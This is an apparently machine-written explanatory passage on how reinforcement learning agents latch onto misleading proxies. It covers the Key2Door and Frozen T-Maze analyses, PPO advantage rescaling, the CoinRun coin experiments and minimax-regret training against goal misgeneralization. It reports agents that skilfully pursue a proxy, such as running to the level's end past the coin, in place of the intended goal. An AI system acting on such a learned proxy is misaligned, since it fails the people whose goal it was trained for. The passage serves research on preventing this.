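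Suau calculates the effect in a version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key, but the code contains only the agent's location. The table shows the scores for moving right from the cell beside the door.

| | Best action taken 50% of the time | Best action taken 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having the key here | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| Value of moving right with the key | 1 | 1 |
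| Advantage of moving right with the key | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Value of moving right without the key | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of moving right without the key | −0.695 | −0.994 |

An agent that learns from values gets a push of 1 towards moving right whenever it has the key, and no push when it doesn't. It nearly always has the key here, so it learns to move right whether or not it has the key. An agent that learns from advantages gets a strong push away from moving right without the key, and hardly any push for moving right with the key once that has become routine.

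The table also suggests why random actions failed to help in Key2Door. With only two actions, replacing 20% of the agent's choices at random still means it takes the best action 90% of the time, so it almost never reaches the door without the key. Weighting by the advantage can't solve this problem alone, because a large weight has no effect on an event that never occurs in the data.

In experiments with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and modified versions of all three environments, while agents trained on values did poorly in the modified versions. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages still responded to the signal throughout the maze after 100,000 steps. They also kept using many routes, while the agents trained on values settled on one route per signal. Some of the benefit may come from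 this wider range of routes, since location is a poor proxy for the signal when routes overlap.

This result seems to conflict with the earlier one, because PPO normally uses advantages and had failed on the ice. Suau's explanation is that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. If all the advantages in a batch are close to 0.006, rescaling makes them large again and removes the effect. PPO without rescaling did better in the modified Key2Door. Larger batches also helped agents trained on values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

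The analysis assumes that Q reflects the full state, as it does when the agent estimates Q from the returns it received. If a network computes Q from the same reduced code, the formula doesn't hold in this form. Suau tested only the three environments from the earlier paper and doesn't claim that advantages guarantee a representation with all the necessary variables.

### When the designer creates the correlation

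In the best-known example of a misleading proxy, the designer creates the correlation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on *CoinRun* levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that such an agent collected the coin on 59.13% of test levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. In the Frozen T-Maze, random movement separates location from signal at once, but no amount of exploration within the *CoinRun* training levels could have separated the coin from the right-hand end. The designer has to change the levels, though a small change can be enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents did much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and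 found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

### A condition under which compression is safe

The argument for small representations needs the stronger condition that the representation is model-sufficient over every state and action the agent may meet in use, including those its training policy avoids. Removing all other information is then safe, because no policy could earn more reward by telling the merged states apart.

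For the Frozen T-Maze, this condition rules out a code that contains only the location, because the agent may be in the upper lane after a purple signal. It allows a code that contains the signal and the location, even on the ice, because where the agent slips depends only on its location. With the painted walls, the condition requires the encoder to handle all four combinations of colour and side. The smallest sufficient code then contains only the dock's side, since the colour is useless.

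Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for classifiers. They assume that the frequency of inputs changes between training and use, but the relation between each input and its label does not. If the training data include every possible input, the minimal sufficient representation for the training data is also the right one for use. If some inputs are missing, it may contain a misleading feature or lack a necessary one. The guarantees for encoders that recover actions likewise required data that covered every state and action.

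This result is about exact solutions, but real training finds approximate ones. As with the television frame that appeared once in 1,000 steps, training puts little pressure on an agent to correct a mistake that rarely matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. With returns between 0 and 1, a policy that follows a proxy everywhere can count as good enough if the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal is no larger than the error that training tolerates.

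In one experiment, a simulated mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training levels. In *CoinRun*, 2% was enough, so the necessary share depends on the task.

Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. All the regret-based methods they tested worked in this maze when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner.

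Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy that comes close to minimising the worst possible regret will do nearly as well as possible under any mixture of the available levels. The guarantee covers only situations that the level generator can produce, and it requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels. Current methods have to estimate regret without knowing the best possible return. In a more complex task with keys and chests, poor estimates made one regret-based method do worse than ordinary training.
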